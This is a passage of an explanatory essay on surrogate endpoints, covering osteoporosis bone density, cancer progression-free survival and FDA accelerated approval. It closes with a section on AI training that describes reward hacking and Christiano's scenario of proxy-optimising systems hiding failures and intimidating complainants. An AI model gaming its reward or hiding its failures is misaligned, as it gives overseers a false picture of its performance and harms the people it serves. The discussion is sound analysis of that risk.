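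| Type of fracture | Trials with 24-month data | People with a fracture | r² at 12 months | r² at 24 months (95% confidence interval) | Threshold at 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spine, seen on X-ray | 14 | 4,402 | 0.59 | 0.73 (0.33 to 0.84) | 1.43% |
| Hip | 14 | 837 | 0.27 | 0.41 (0.02 to 0.65) | 3.07% |
| Outside the spine | 15 | 6,440 | 0.27 | 0.53 (0.11 to 0.72) | 2.13% |
| All that caused symptoms | 15 | 7,353 | 0.46 | 0.71 (0.32 to 0.83) | 2.04% |
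| All | 15 | 10,459 | 0.44 | 0.66 (0.25 to 0.80) | 1.83% |

The association was strong for spinal fractures and much weaker for hip fractures, which are the most dangerous. Hip fractures are rare, so each trial measured its effect on them imprecisely, and this noise lowers the r² even if the underlying relation is strong. The intervals are wide for every type of fracture because the analysis has only 14 or 15 observations, however many patients each trial enrolled. Under IQWiG's rule, even spinal fractures would fall in the middle category, since the interval for the correlation runs from about 0.57 to 0.92.

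Density at 24 months predicted fractures better than density at 12 months. The thresholds at 12 months are lower (0.84% for spinal fractures, for example) because density has had less time to rise, so a 1% change after one year is a sign of a larger change later.

Passing a threshold predicts some reduction in fractures, but the reduction may be too small to matter to patients. Eastell and colleagues therefore used 16 of the trials to calculate thresholds for larger benefits. A drug has to raise hip density by 3.0% more than placebo before it is predicted to reduce spinal fractures by more than 30%. For hip fractures, the threshold is 5.8%, which none of the 16 trials reached.

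Eastell and colleagues also checked how often drugs that passed a threshold had reduced fractures. Some trials counted several times, once for each type of fracture. Fractures fell significantly in 27 of 28 cases among the trials that had supplied the thresholds, and in 10 of 11 among other trials. This is weaker support than it looks, because they counted only cases with enough fractures for 80% power, and they calculated the power from the effect the trial had observed. A trial with 80% power for its own observed effect will nearly always have a significant result, so the check could hardly fail unless a drug significantly increased fractures. A 2026 simulation by SABRE researchers, cited by Kawaguchi, is more informative. They repeatedly drew simulated trials of about 500 people from the real data, and conclusions based on density generally agreed with conclusions based on fractures.

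SABRE applied to FDA in 2018. The agency accepted its full plan in 2022 and said in March 2024 that it would decide by January 2025. In July 2025, during the review, it allowed one company, Entera Bio, to use bone density in its main trial. It qualified the measure on December 19, 2025, almost a year late and 12 years after the project began. The Institute for Progress reports that SABRE spent about $2 million in total, less than half a per cent of the cost of a typical fracture trial. The academics did the work alongside their other jobs and took small grants where they could, including one from the National Dairy Council. No single company had much reason to pay for the work, because any company could use the result.

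The FDA qualified the percentage change in total hip density after 24 months for late-stage trials in postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. Trials can measure it instead of counting fractures, but they still have to monitor side effects. Merck's drug odanacatib raised hip density by 4.6% more than placebo and reduced fractures, as the thresholds would predict. Merck abandoned it because a trial with more than 16,000 women showed an increased risk of stroke. A trial with 250 women per group would probably have missed this. If the drug had doubled the risk from 1% to 2%, the treated group would have had only two or three extra strokes on average.

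### How fluoride fits in

Sodium fluoride was the only drug in the check that passed a threshold yet significantly increased fractures. It raised density in the neck of the thigh bone by 4.5% after two years. The fluoride trial was not used to estimate the thresholds, and it's fair to ask whether SABRE's conclusion holds despite its result.

Eastell and colleagues argue that fluoride is a special case because it works differently from other osteoporosis drugs. Most of these drugs act on the cells that break down and rebuild bone. Fluoride enters the bone mineral and changes its chemistry, which made the new bone brittle. Animal tests and bone biopsies can detect this kind of damage. The SABRE team proposed requiring companies to show in preclinical studies that bone strength rises with bone mass before they rely on bone density in a trial. The Institute for Progress goes further and calls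 the fluoride results largely irrelevant to modern drugs.

The explanation is convincing for fluoride, but researchers worked it out after the fracture trial had failed. The SABRE team also left out trials of strontium ranelate, because strontium in bone makes the density reading misleadingly high. Their regression therefore covers only drugs for which there was already no special reason to distrust a scan. These exclusions are sensible, but they make the case for bone density depend on laboratory tests of bone strength as well as on the association across trials. A drug that weakened bone in a way those tests don't detect could still pass.

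### Progression-free survival in bowel and breast cancer

The same surrogate can predict outcomes well in one disease and poorly in another. The Institute for Progress describes progression-free survival as highly predictive of overall survival in advanced bowel cancer, but as having little validity in breast cancer. The FDA approved bevacizumab for breast cancer based on progression-free survival and later withdrew the approval.

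The evidence for bowel cancer that Burzykowski summarises comes from 13 trials with 4,352 patients. Ten older trials compared fluorouracil plus leucovorin with fluorouracil alone or with raltitrexed, a related drug. The investigators used three newer trials, with 1,263 patients, for validation. These trials added irinotecan or oxaliplatin, which the older ones had not tested, so they were a better test of the line than the trials that produced it. But every trial compared chemotherapies based on fluorouracil or a close relative, so the validation covers only one kind of treatment.

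One likely reason for the difference between cancers is how long patients live after their cancer progresses. Suppose a drug extends the average time to progression from six months to nine and has no effect after that. If patients live another eight months, average survival rises from 14 months to 17, a hazard ratio of roughly 0.82. If they live another 30 months, it rises from 36 months to 39, a hazard ratio of about 0.92. The gain is three months in both cases, but a trial would need about 830 deaths to detect it in the first and about 4,900 in the second. Over 30 months, patients will also receive several other treatments, which may differ between the groups.

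A weak association in breast cancer may therefore reflect trials that were too small to measure survival effects, as well as drugs that didn't prolong life. Either way, investigators can't confidently predict survival from progression. If patients live for years after progression, delaying it by a few months may also matter less to them.

### Surrogates without a published meta-analysis

Few surrogates have been through this kind of test. The Institute for Progress cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogates used in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22, the reviewers found no published meta-analysis linking effects on the surrogate to effects on patients' outcomes. Only three of the other 15 showed consistently strong associations.

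Some of the 22 may be good surrogates. For some diseases, too few trials may have measured both endpoints, and the FDA-NIH working group accepts other evidence when a marker is part of the disease itself. But the 15 that researchers tested give little reason to assume that the rest would pass. The think tank complains that the FDA demands the most evidence for new surrogates and rarely re-examines old ones, which remain acceptable largely because the FDA has accepted them before. Only four other surrogates are now going through the qualification programme. Bone density was an unusually easy case, because decades of trials had already recorded the data. For a newly discovered marker, researchers would first have to run the trials.

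### Applying the relation to a new class of drug

Even a strong association across past trials is useful for predicting a new drug's effect only if it carries over to that drug. Statisticians call this step transport. Using a surrogate threshold effect requires assuming that the new trial is another draw from the same population of trials. That is plausible for the fifth drug in a class but much less so for the first drug in a new class.

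Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials*, looked at this question for osteoporosis. Of the 22 placebo-controlled trials, 17 tested drugs that slow the breakdown of bone. The other five were too few to analyse separately, so the researchers compared the results of all 22 trials with those of these 17. For spinal fractures at 24 months, the r² was 0.73 for all drugs and 0.78 for drugs that slow breakdown. This comparison shows little, because 12 of the 14 trials used to calculate the first figure were also used to calculate the second.

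The individual trials of other drugs are better evidence. Romosozumab, which also stimulates bone formation, raised hip density by 6% in one year, far more than any other drug, and its reduction in fractures was still within the range the line predicted. Odanacatib preserves bone formation while slowing breakdown, and its results were close to the line or slightly better. In three further trials, patients took a bone-building drug and then one that slows breakdown. All three passed the thresholds and had fewer fractures. In one, romosozumab followed by alendronate raised density by 3.8% more than alendronate alone and halved the odds of a spinal fracture.

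These results support using bone density for new drugs that act on bone cells. They are less helpful for drugs that work in other ways, and Kawaguchi suggests that the FDA may need additional evidence for those. The trials also enrolled almost only postmenopausal women who had not taken osteoporosis drugs before.

Hsiao and colleagues designed their measure of how far the relation could change before harm became plausible for cases where only one earlier trial recorded both the surrogate and the outcome. From that trial they estimate two curves, μ₁(s) and μ₀(s), the average outcome of treated and untreated patients with surrogate value s. A computer then generates hundreds of altered pairs of curves that wander randomly around the originals. For each pair, it predicts the drug's effect in the new trial:

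effect = average of μ₁(S) over treated patients − average of μ₀(S) over untreated patients

The "resilience probability" is the share of negative results. Despite the name, a low value is reassuring, because it means few of the altered curves imply harm. The "resilience bound" is the effect that 90% of the simulated results exceed, and the "resilience set" is the range of alterations for which this bound stays at or above zero.

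They applied the method to two trials that compared three HIV drugs with two. The surrogate was the change in CD4 count over 24 weeks, and the outcome was the change in the amount of virus in the blood. In the earlier trial, with 830 patients, investigators had measured both. In the later trial, with 352 patients, the outcome was missing. The resilience probability was 1.4%, which suggests a low risk of the surrogate paradox.

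But the 1.4% depends on how far the researchers allowed the curves to deviate, and a single earlier trial can't show how much deviation is realistic. Under their formula, doubling the allowed deviation would raise the probability to about 14%. The resilience set is therefore more useful than the single probability, since readers can judge for themselves which changes are plausible.

With several earlier trials, investigators can estimate how much the curves vary. Hsiao and Parast do this, and in simulations their estimates of the risk of harm were close to the true values. With ten earlier trials of 200 patients each, the average estimate was 3.4% when the true risk was 2.9%, and 57% when it was 59%. But the simulated data came from the kind of model that the method assumes.

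Hsiao and Parast's example with real data is much less convincing. It compares risperidone with haloperidol in patients with schizophrenia, treating each of 28 psychiatrists as a separate trial and using an 18-item symptom scale as a surrogate for a 30-item one. Hsiao and Parast held back two psychiatrists and used the other 26 to predict the results for those two. The resilience probability was 0.15 for the psychiatrist whose patients had done better on the short scale but worse on the long one, and 0.02 for the psychiatrist whose patients had done better on both. The probabilities are in the right order, but their standard errors were 0.35 and 0.31, so the difference could easily be chance. All the psychiatrists also compared the same two drugs, so the example doesn't test whether the predictions carry over to a new drug.

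Liu and colleagues address a different kind of transport, from the patients in a trial to a population with a different mix of characteristics, such as an older one. They consider many possible pairings of patients' results with and without the drug, and measure how much the surrogate improves predictions under the least favourable pairing. This worst-case measure falls towards zero when the data are compatible with a misleading surrogate. But it assumes that patients with the same starting characteristics would respond in the same way in both populations, and it doesn't cover a switch to another drug.

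All these methods are based on data from treatments that investigators have already tested. If past drugs affected patients almost entirely through the surrogate, the curves will have varied little and the estimated risk for a new drug will be low, even if that drug has a harmful effect that none of the others had. Estimates based on trials of other osteoporosis drugs would have given little warning about fluoride.

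## Approving drugs on unproven surrogates: the record

Collecting enough trials to test a surrogate can take decades, and people with a fatal disease can't wait that long. Since 1992, accelerated approval has let companies sell drugs for such diseases based on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict benefit, provided they then run a confirmatory trial. It has brought patients some excellent drugs years earlier, along with many that never showed a benefit.

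### HIV and the 1992 rule

The FDA approved zidovudine, the first HIV drug, in 1987, after a trial in people with advanced disease in which 19 patients died on placebo and 1 died on the drug. The patients were so ill that the trial could measure survival within months. Trials in healthier people would take years, and thousands of Americans were already dying of AIDS each year. In October 1988, protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to new drugs.

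The FDA approved the next drug, didanosine (ddI), in 1991, mainly because it improved CD4 counts. "We took a risk when we approved ddI," the FDA commissioner David Kessler said the following year. BioWorld reported that he felt a new vote by the agency's advisers had, on balance, proved the decision right. But most of the advisers thought the data were inadequate for deciding when to switch patients from zidovudine to didanosine.

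Kessler called the didanosine decision a model for accelerated approval, which the FDA proposed in April 1992 and adopted that December in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval* (1992). Paul Leber, director of the agency's neuropharmacology division, objected. According to The Pink Sheet's *FDA Accelerated Approval Reg Is Inconsistent With FD&C Act*, he wrote that the proposal relied on "the speculations of experts" about unvalidated surrogates, which he found hard to reconcile with the legal requirement for "substantial evidence" that a drug works. The FDA acknowledged that a surrogate might not be causally related to the outcome, or that a drug might do less good and more harm than expected, which only large, long trials could reveal.

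### CD4 counts and viral load

Within months, Concorde, the large zidovudine trial that Ellenberg cited, cast doubt on CD4 counts, the surrogate used in the didanosine decision. Its investigators randomly assigned 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms to start zidovudine immediately or wait until they became ill. Those who started immediately had higher CD4 counts, but after three years 92% of them were alive, compared with 94% of those who waited.

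*When to start antiretroviral treatment?*, a history of the controversy, names Concorde as one reason many scientists, doctors and activists were reluctant to recommend early treatment. US guidelines had advised treatment once the CD4 count fell to 500 cells per microlitre. They lowered the threshold to 350 in 2001 and 200 in 2003, then raised it in two steps and removed it in 2013. In 2015 the START trial found that starting a modern drug combination while the count was still above 500 cut serious illness and death by more than half. Concorde had tested a single drug, to which HIV usually becomes resistant, so its result did not apply to combinations that suppress the virus for years.

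The clearest evidence against relying on CD4 counts alone came from interleukin-2, an immune-signalling protein that makes CD4 cells multiply. In the ESPRIT trial, 4,111 people took HIV drugs with or without interleukin-2. Adding interleukin-2 raised CD4 counts by about 160 cells per microlitre, but the hazard ratio for serious HIV-related illness or death was 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.16). Extra CD4 cells are a good sign when a drug produces them by suppressing the virus, but those produced by interleukin-2 gave no detectable protection.

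Viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, is closer to the cause of the disease. The FDA approved the first protease inhibitors, a new class of HIV drugs, in 1995 and 1996. In 1997, a trial with 1,156 patients found that adding one of them, indinavir, to two older drugs halved the rate of AIDS or death. The FDA then began to accept viral load for traditional approval too, generally asking for 24 weeks of data for accelerated approval and 48 for traditional. *Clinical trial simulation of antiviral drugs* describes how viral load, like blood pressure, allows smaller and shorter trials. But viral load doesn't measure a drug's toxicity. Didanosine suppresses HIV but can cause fatal inflammation of the pancreas, and doctors have largely stopped using it.

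### How accelerated approval works

The rules now come from the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, and the agency explains them in FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024). The process has four steps:

1. The company shows that its drug treats a serious or life-threatening condition and offers a meaningful advantage over existing treatments.
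2. Trials show that the drug affects a surrogate, or an early clinical measure, that the FDA judges reasonably likely to predict benefit.
3. By the date of approval, the FDA sets the conditions for a confirmatory trial, such as enrolment targets and a completion date. The drug's label must describe the uncertainty about its benefit, and the company reports on the trial about every 180 days.
4. If the trial verifies the benefit, the FDA converts the drug to traditional approval. The agency may withdraw the drug if the trial fails, if the company doesn't pursue it diligently, if other evidence undermines the drug's safety or efficacy, or if the company promotes it misleadingly.

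The law requires the usual standard of evidence for the drug's effect on the surrogate. Whether that effect helps patients remains uncertain, so the guidance advises against accelerated approval where a confirmatory trial would not be feasible.

The last two steps have caused the most trouble. Once a drug is on sale, patients have less reason to join a trial that may give them something else, and the company earns money while the drug's benefit is still unconfirmed. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026), a review of the programme for the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a US body that assesses the value of drugs, cites a 2022 federal inspection of 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials. For 35 of them, the trials had passed their original completion dates. Withdrawal was slow too. The FDA took 30 months to remove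 Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, after first proposing its withdrawal, because the manufacturer appealed.

Congress strengthened the FDA's powers in December 2022. The agency can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug on a surrogate. Companies must report on these trials twice as often, and a faster procedure for contested withdrawals lets them appeal in writing and meet with the commissioner or a delegate. The FDA used its new powers to remove Pepaxto, a drug for multiple myeloma, seven months after proposing to withdraw it. Pepaxto's confirmatory trial had found longer progression-free survival but no sign of longer overall survival.

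The FDA still has a lot of discretion over whether a confirmatory trial must be under way before approval. Gibson Dunn's *FDA to require confirmatory trials be underway prior to accelerated approval* (2025), a law firm's note on separate draft guidance, quotes the agency as saying it "generally intends" to require a trial in progress. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the FDA looks for a realistic completion date, evidence of progress and the start of enrolment. But in September 2025 the agency approved elamipretide for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease with fewer than 150 known living patients in the United States, and gave the company until early 2026 to start enrolling patients. The FDA's web page for the main guidance, *Accelerated Approval* (2024), still labelled it a draft in April 2026.

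### How many approvals led to a benefit

The FDA granted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis in which half of them were converted to traditional approvals, after a median of 3.2 years. But conversion is a poor measure of success, because the FDA has converted many drugs without evidence that they help patients live longer or better.

Cancer drugs account for most accelerated approvals. Ian Liu, Edward Cliff and colleagues at Harvard took all 46 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017 and looked for confirmatory trials that showed longer survival or better quality of life, as the American Association for Cancer Research reported in *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024). After a median of 6.3 years, 43% had shown such a benefit. The FDA had converted 63% to regular approval, companies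 or the agency had withdrawn 22%, and 15% were still awaiting a result. At least nine of the 29 conversions therefore came without a demonstrated benefit in survival or quality of life.

Excluding the seven approvals with no result yet raises the figure from 43% to 51%. Some of the drugs without a demonstrated benefit may still work, because a trial can miss a gain in survival if it is small or if patients in the control group switch to the new drug. But the researchers counted any statistically significant improvement as a benefit, including ones that patients might not notice.

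They also examined what the FDA had accepted as confirmation for the 48 cancer approvals from 2013 to 2023 that it had converted to regular approval. Overall survival was the basis for 40% of them and progression-free survival for 44%. Another 14% relied on response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount, with or without the duration of the response. One was converted even though its confirmatory trial was negative. In more than half of the conversions, then, the trial meant to check a surrogate used a surrogate itself. This may be reasonable in a cancer where progression-free survival predicts overall survival well, but PI3K inhibitors show the risk elsewhere.

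Withdrawals have become more common. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six withdrawn cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since. Studies disagree about whether conversions have become faster. Liu and Cliff's team found that the average wait rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years over their study period. An analysis cited by Kaltenboeck and colleagues found that it fell from 4.3 years for 1992–2013 to 2.3 for 2014–2024. That fall may be partly an artefact, because recent approvals that are slow to convert are not yet in the average.

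### What patients gained from earlier access

Counting successful drugs gives a rarely used drug the same weight as one that helped thousands of people. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) counted patients instead. They studied people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for those aged 65 and over. For each of 90 cancer approvals from 2012 to 2020, they used insurance claims to estimate how many of these people started the drug before the FDA converted or withdrew the approval, with a cut-off at the end of 2020. They then used survival curves from the clinical trials to model how much longer these patients lived than they would have on the comparison treatment.

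An estimated 178,708 people got early access and together gained 76,164 years of life, an average of about five months each. The gains were very uneven. Only 45% of patients took a drug for a use in which it extended survival, although 80% took one that the FDA later converted to regular approval. Three approvals produced 68% of the gain: nivolumab for melanoma, and pembrolizumab and pemetrexed for lung cancer. The other 87 together produced about 24,000 years.

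Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained (95% confidence interval $180,000 to $374,000). The cost per year gained ranged from $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer. US analysts often consider $100,000 to $150,000 reasonable value for a year in good health, so the programme looks expensive overall, though its best drugs look cheap.

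When a prescription could have been for more than one use, Naci and colleagues assigned it to the one with a survival benefit, which probably inflates their estimate of the gain. Their model omits improvements in quality of life and covers only older patients. Another study, cited by Kaltenboeck and colleagues, estimated that 911,000 patients had gained 263,000 years of life by 2022, or between three and four months each. Both estimates suggest that early access to cancer drugs has, on balance, extended lives.

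### The move towards response rate and regular approval

Regulators can also approve cancer drugs on a surrogate without requiring a confirmatory trial. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, reports a JAMA study by Brian Shkabari and colleagues of 385 approvals of drugs for adult cancers, excluding blood cancers, from 2006 to 2025. Just over a quarter were accelerated approvals. Most were regular approvals based on surrogates, often for new uses of existing drugs.

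| Share of approvals | 2006–2010 | 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main endpoint: overall survival | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Main endpoint: progression-free survival | 36.7% | 32.9% |
| Main endpoint: response rate | 10.0% | 42.6% |
| Single-arm trial | 12.9% | 37.2% |

In a single-arm trial, every patient takes the drug, so there is no comparison group. Response rate suits such trials because advanced tumours rarely shrink on their own, so investigators can credit the drug with most of the responses. They can't credit it with longer survival, because they don't know how long the patients would have lived without it. Shkabari and colleagues note that response rate correlates with survival even more weakly than progression-free survival does.

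They are most concerned that regular approval removes the "safety net" of a confirmatory trial. Some of these approvals may be justified, for instance when a drug already known to extend life in one cancer shrinks most tumours in a closely related one. But accelerated approval at least requires a trial to check whether the drug benefits patients. If critics make that route too unattractive, the FDA may give drugs with equally weak evidence regular approval instead.

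### Bevacizumab in breast cancer

Bevacizumab (Avastin) blocks the growth of the blood vessels that feed a tumour. In a trial of 722 patients with advanced breast cancer, adding it to the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel extended median progression-free survival from about six months to eleven, but did not clearly improve overall survival. The FDA's advisers narrowly voted against approval, but the agency granted accelerated approval in February 2008.

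Later trials combined bevacizumab with other chemotherapies and again found no gain in overall survival. The two main ones did find that it delayed progression by roughly one to three months, although Kaltenboeck and colleagues write that the later trials showed no benefit in progression-free survival. The original estimate may have been too high, since doctors and patients in the original trial knew who was taking bevacizumab, which could have influenced decisions about when a cancer had progressed. Bevacizumab may also work better with paclitaxel, which the original trial used, than with the other chemotherapies.

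Bevacizumab can cause severe high blood pressure, bleeding and holes in the bowel. Kaltenboeck and colleagues attribute the lack of a survival benefit partly to deaths from the treatment. In December 2010 the FDA proposed to withdraw the approval. The manufacturer, Genentech, appealed, and some patients who believed the drug was keeping them alive spoke against withdrawal at a public hearing. The agency withdrew the approval in November 2011. European regulators, who had seen much the same evidence, continued to allow bevacizumab with paclitaxel.

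The people Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed often said the system had worked as intended in this case, since the trials took place and the FDA acted on them. But patients had used the drug for nearly four years, including almost a year during the appeal.

### Aducanumab and later amyloid drugs

Aducanumab (Aduhelm) is an antibody that removes amyloid plaques from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, ran two large, nearly identical trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, and stopped both in 2019 when an interim analysis predicted failure. The drug had removed a lot of amyloid in both trials. When more data came in, patients on the higher dose had declined slightly more slowly than those on placebo in EMERGE, but not in ENGAGE.

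The FDA's advisers voted against traditional approval for aducanumab. In June 2021 the agency granted accelerated approval instead, on the grounds that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients. Three advisers resigned. The main objection, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, is that accelerated approval is meant for drugs whose clinical benefit is still unknown, whereas Biogen had already measured aducanumab's effect on patients and the results were inadequate. Biogen initially charged $56,000 a year, and Medicare decided to pay only for patients in approved studies. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024, along with the confirmatory trial, which was not due to report until about 2030, so that trial will not show whether aducanumab worked.

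Other companies then finished trials of similar antibodies. The table gives the difference from placebo on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, where a negative number means slower decline. The first four trials followed patients for about 18 months, and the gantenerumab trials followed them for 27 months.

| Drug | Trial | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Aducanumab, high dose | EMERGE | −0.39 (−0.69 to −0.09) |
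| Aducanumab, high dose | ENGAGE | +0.03 (−0.26 to +0.33) |
| Lecanemab | Clarity AD | −0.45 (−0.67 to −0.23) |
| Donanemab | TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2 | −0.70 (−0.95 to −0.45) |
| Gantenerumab | GRADUATE I | −0.31 (−0.66 to +0.05) |
| Gantenerumab | GRADUATE II | −0.19 (−0.55 to +0.17) |

Together, these results suggest that removing amyloid slows the disease, but only a little. Doctors disagree about whether patients or their families would notice a difference of half a point. The antibodies can also make the brain swell or bleed, which an amyloid scan does not measure. Brain scans showed swelling in about 13% of patients on lecanemab and 24% of those on donanemab. The swelling usually caused no symptoms but was occasionally fatal.

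The FDA's judgment that amyloid was a reasonable surrogate therefore looks better than it did in 2021. But the evidence for that judgment came from companies that measured patients' decline, and it doesn't establish that aducanumab itself works. Lecanemab also shows how accelerated approval can cause less trouble. Its confirmatory trial had already finished when the FDA granted accelerated approval in January 2023, and the agency converted it to full approval six months later.

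### The dispute over speed

Supporters of early approval point out that waiting also harms patients. Accelerated approval gave people early access to imatinib, which transformed the treatment of chronic myeloid leukaemia, and to the first effective HIV combinations. Merck, which makes pembrolizumab, estimates that accelerated approval brought the drug to patients about three years sooner. When drugs are approved early, some will unavoidably fail their confirmatory trials. Citeline's *Accelerated Approval Under Review By US FDA* quotes FDA officials who worry that "the bar's too high" if every drug passes.

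A simple calculation shows when the gamble is worth taking. Let p be the chance that a drug works, B the benefit to patients who get it early if it does, and H the harm to them if it doesn't. Early approval helps these patients on average if

p × B > (1 − p) × H

In Liu and Cliff's study, 43% of cancer approvals had shown a benefit. If p is 0.43, early approval is worthwhile unless a failed drug does more than three quarters as much harm as a successful one does good. Someone who will soon die of cancer and has no other treatment may have little to lose. The heart attack survivors in CAST had much more to lose, because they mostly felt well and had years to live. The calculation leaves out the cost of the drugs and assumes that a confirmatory trial will eventually show which drugs work.

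Speed also affects which drugs companies develop. The economic study that the Institute for Progress cites on blood cancers and solid tumours estimated that each year cut from a drug's time to market raises research investment by 7% to 23%. Research on slow diseases has the most to gain, because companies otherwise avoid it. But if the FDA accepts a weak surrogate, companies will invest in drugs that improve the surrogate, whether or not patients benefit.

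The think tank wants to produce better surrogates rather than accept weaker evidence. As with bone density, no single company has much reason to pay for validation, so it proposes collective funding, along with regular audits of the surrogates the FDA already accepts. This is the most attractive proposal in the debate because it would speed up trials without exposing patients to more risk. But it is slow, and it can't help people who need a treatment now for a disease with no good surrogate.

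Critics concentrate on what happens after approval, when evidence of harm often arrives before evidence of benefit. Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out that a safety board monitors patients in a confirmatory trial but not people prescribed the same drug. Obeticholic acid (Ocaliva), a treatment for a rare liver disease, received accelerated approval in 2016. Its confirmatory trial did not show that it reduced deaths or liver transplants, and some patients suffered serious liver injuries. In 2024 the FDA refused to grant the drug full approval but left it on sale while considering more data, including a favourable comparison with untreated patients outside the trial. The company withdrew it at the FDA's request in 2025.

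The FDA has also accepted very small effects on a surrogate. Eteplirsen (Exondys 51) makes the body produce a shortened form of dystrophin, the muscle protein that boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy lack. People with a milder form of the disease typically have 10% to 50% of the normal level, and key FDA staff thought a drug would need to reach at least 10%. Eteplirsen reached less than 1%, and the agency approved it in 2016. Even if reaching 10% reliably predicted a benefit, that would be little evidence that reaching 1% helps patients. A decade later the manufacturer, Sarepta, still sells the drug without confirmatory data. In 2025 Sarepta published trials of two similar drugs, which found no significant difference from placebo in patients' ability to climb stairs after 96 weeks.

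Required studies also run late for drugs that did not receive accelerated approval. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, describes Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases. The FDA approved it in 2021 on condition that its manufacturer run a further study of safety risks, including liver damage. Four years after approval, the study had enrolled 21 of the planned 300 patients, and the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug had possibly or probably caused.

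The FDA's recent decisions on cancer drugs have been fairly strict. On September 30, 2026, it withdrew the accelerated approval of lurbinectedin (Zepzelca) for small cell lung cancer that had grown during or after chemotherapy, because a confirmatory trial had not shown longer survival (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). The drug had been sold for that use for six years, and it keeps a separate approval, granted in 2025, as maintenance treatment in combination with another drug. The same month, Merck and Daiichi Sankyo stopped seeking accelerated approval for another lung cancer drug after the FDA indicated that their data would not support it (Fidler, 2026, *Merck, Daiichi end plans to seek speedy approval of lung cancer ADC*).

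For rare diseases, by contrast, the agency announced on October 14, 2026 a plan for more flexible reviews, which Jensen (2026) describes in *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*. These patients often have no other treatment, so the case for speed is strong. But if a country has only a few hundred patients, investigators may never be able to run a trial large enough to detect a modest benefit, and an approval meant to be provisional could become permanent by default.

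## Fast measures in AI training and the outcomes they stand for

When the FDA approves a drug on an unproven surrogate, it can require the company to test later whether patients benefit. AI developers routinely train and release systems on unproven surrogates and rarely run a trial afterwards. But a few recent studies have measured both a fast signal and something closer to what people wanted from the system.

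### How the medical terms apply

The medical terms carry over fairly directly, as the example of a tutoring chatbot shows.

| Medicine | AI | Tutoring chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | A change to a model or its training | Training on students' ratings |
| Comparison group | People or projects using the old version | Students who keep the old chatbot |
| Surrogate endpoint | A rater's approval, a thumbs-up, a reward-model score or a passed test | Students' ratings of explanations |
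| Clinical outcome | What happens to the person or project later | Exam results months later |
| Individual-level association | Whether better-rated answers go with better outcomes | Whether students who give high ratings do well in the exam |
| Trial-level association | Whether changes that raise ratings more also improve outcomes more | Whether updates that raise ratings also raise exam results |

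An A/B test is a randomised trial that assigns each live user to one of two versions of a system. Its endpoints are usually ratings and usage, so it measures the effect on the surrogate. An offline evaluation scores a system on stored tasks before release. It involves no users and is more like testing a drug in a laboratory.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes the true value of an output y for a prompt x, written r*(x, y), which developers can't observe, from the proxy reward, r̃(x, y). The difference, r* − r̃, is the "proxy gap", and its causes depend on where the reward comes from. A reward model reduces many people's varied preferences to one number, and an LLM judge has its own blind spots. An automatic check on a mathematical answer covers only the result, so a lucky guess scores the same as a sound derivation. Any of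 these gaps can lead to reward hacking, in which the model learns to produce outputs that score well without being good.

This notation assigns every answer a true value. But a student's exam result depends on hundreds of answers, as well as on teachers and homework, and nobody can trace it to a single answer. Medical trials avoid this problem by following patients and comparing groups. AI developers could compare groups of students too, but they would get one result per student, and training needs a score for each answer.

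Some fast measures are the outcome itself rather than a surrogate for it, such as a person's reaction to a joke they asked for, since they wanted to be amused. But when someone asks for advice about a business, they want the business to do well, and their rating at the end of the conversation is only a forecast of whether it will.

### Christiano's argument

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method of training AI systems on people's ratings, argued that machine learning favours goals with quick, measurable results. For example, a campaigner who wants Bob to vote for a candidate called Alice can try many ways of persuading him and see which ones work. But if the campaigner wants to help Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, no quick result shows whether the help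 was any good. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to make people feel certain than to increase their knowledge.

People already find measurable goals easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure. Christiano thinks machine learning will widen the difference because it can search through a huge number of strategies for the ones that score best. He expects people to build proxies for what they want, and the proxies to diverge from it. For example, automated law enforcement designed to reduce complaints and make people feel safe might hide its failures and intimidate people who complain. For a while people will notice such problems and improve the proxies. But as the systems become more complex, fixing the proxies will also require trial and error, which will depend on some other measurable goal. There may never be a moment when everyone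 agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer for a while.

Christiano's argument assumes that trial and error will mostly remain impractical for slow outcomes. Medicine gives some reason to doubt this. CAST produced an answer within two years, but only because a public agency paid for the trial and deaths are easy to count. It is much harder to measure whether someone is living a good life or has worked out what is true, so the argument is stronger for goals like these.

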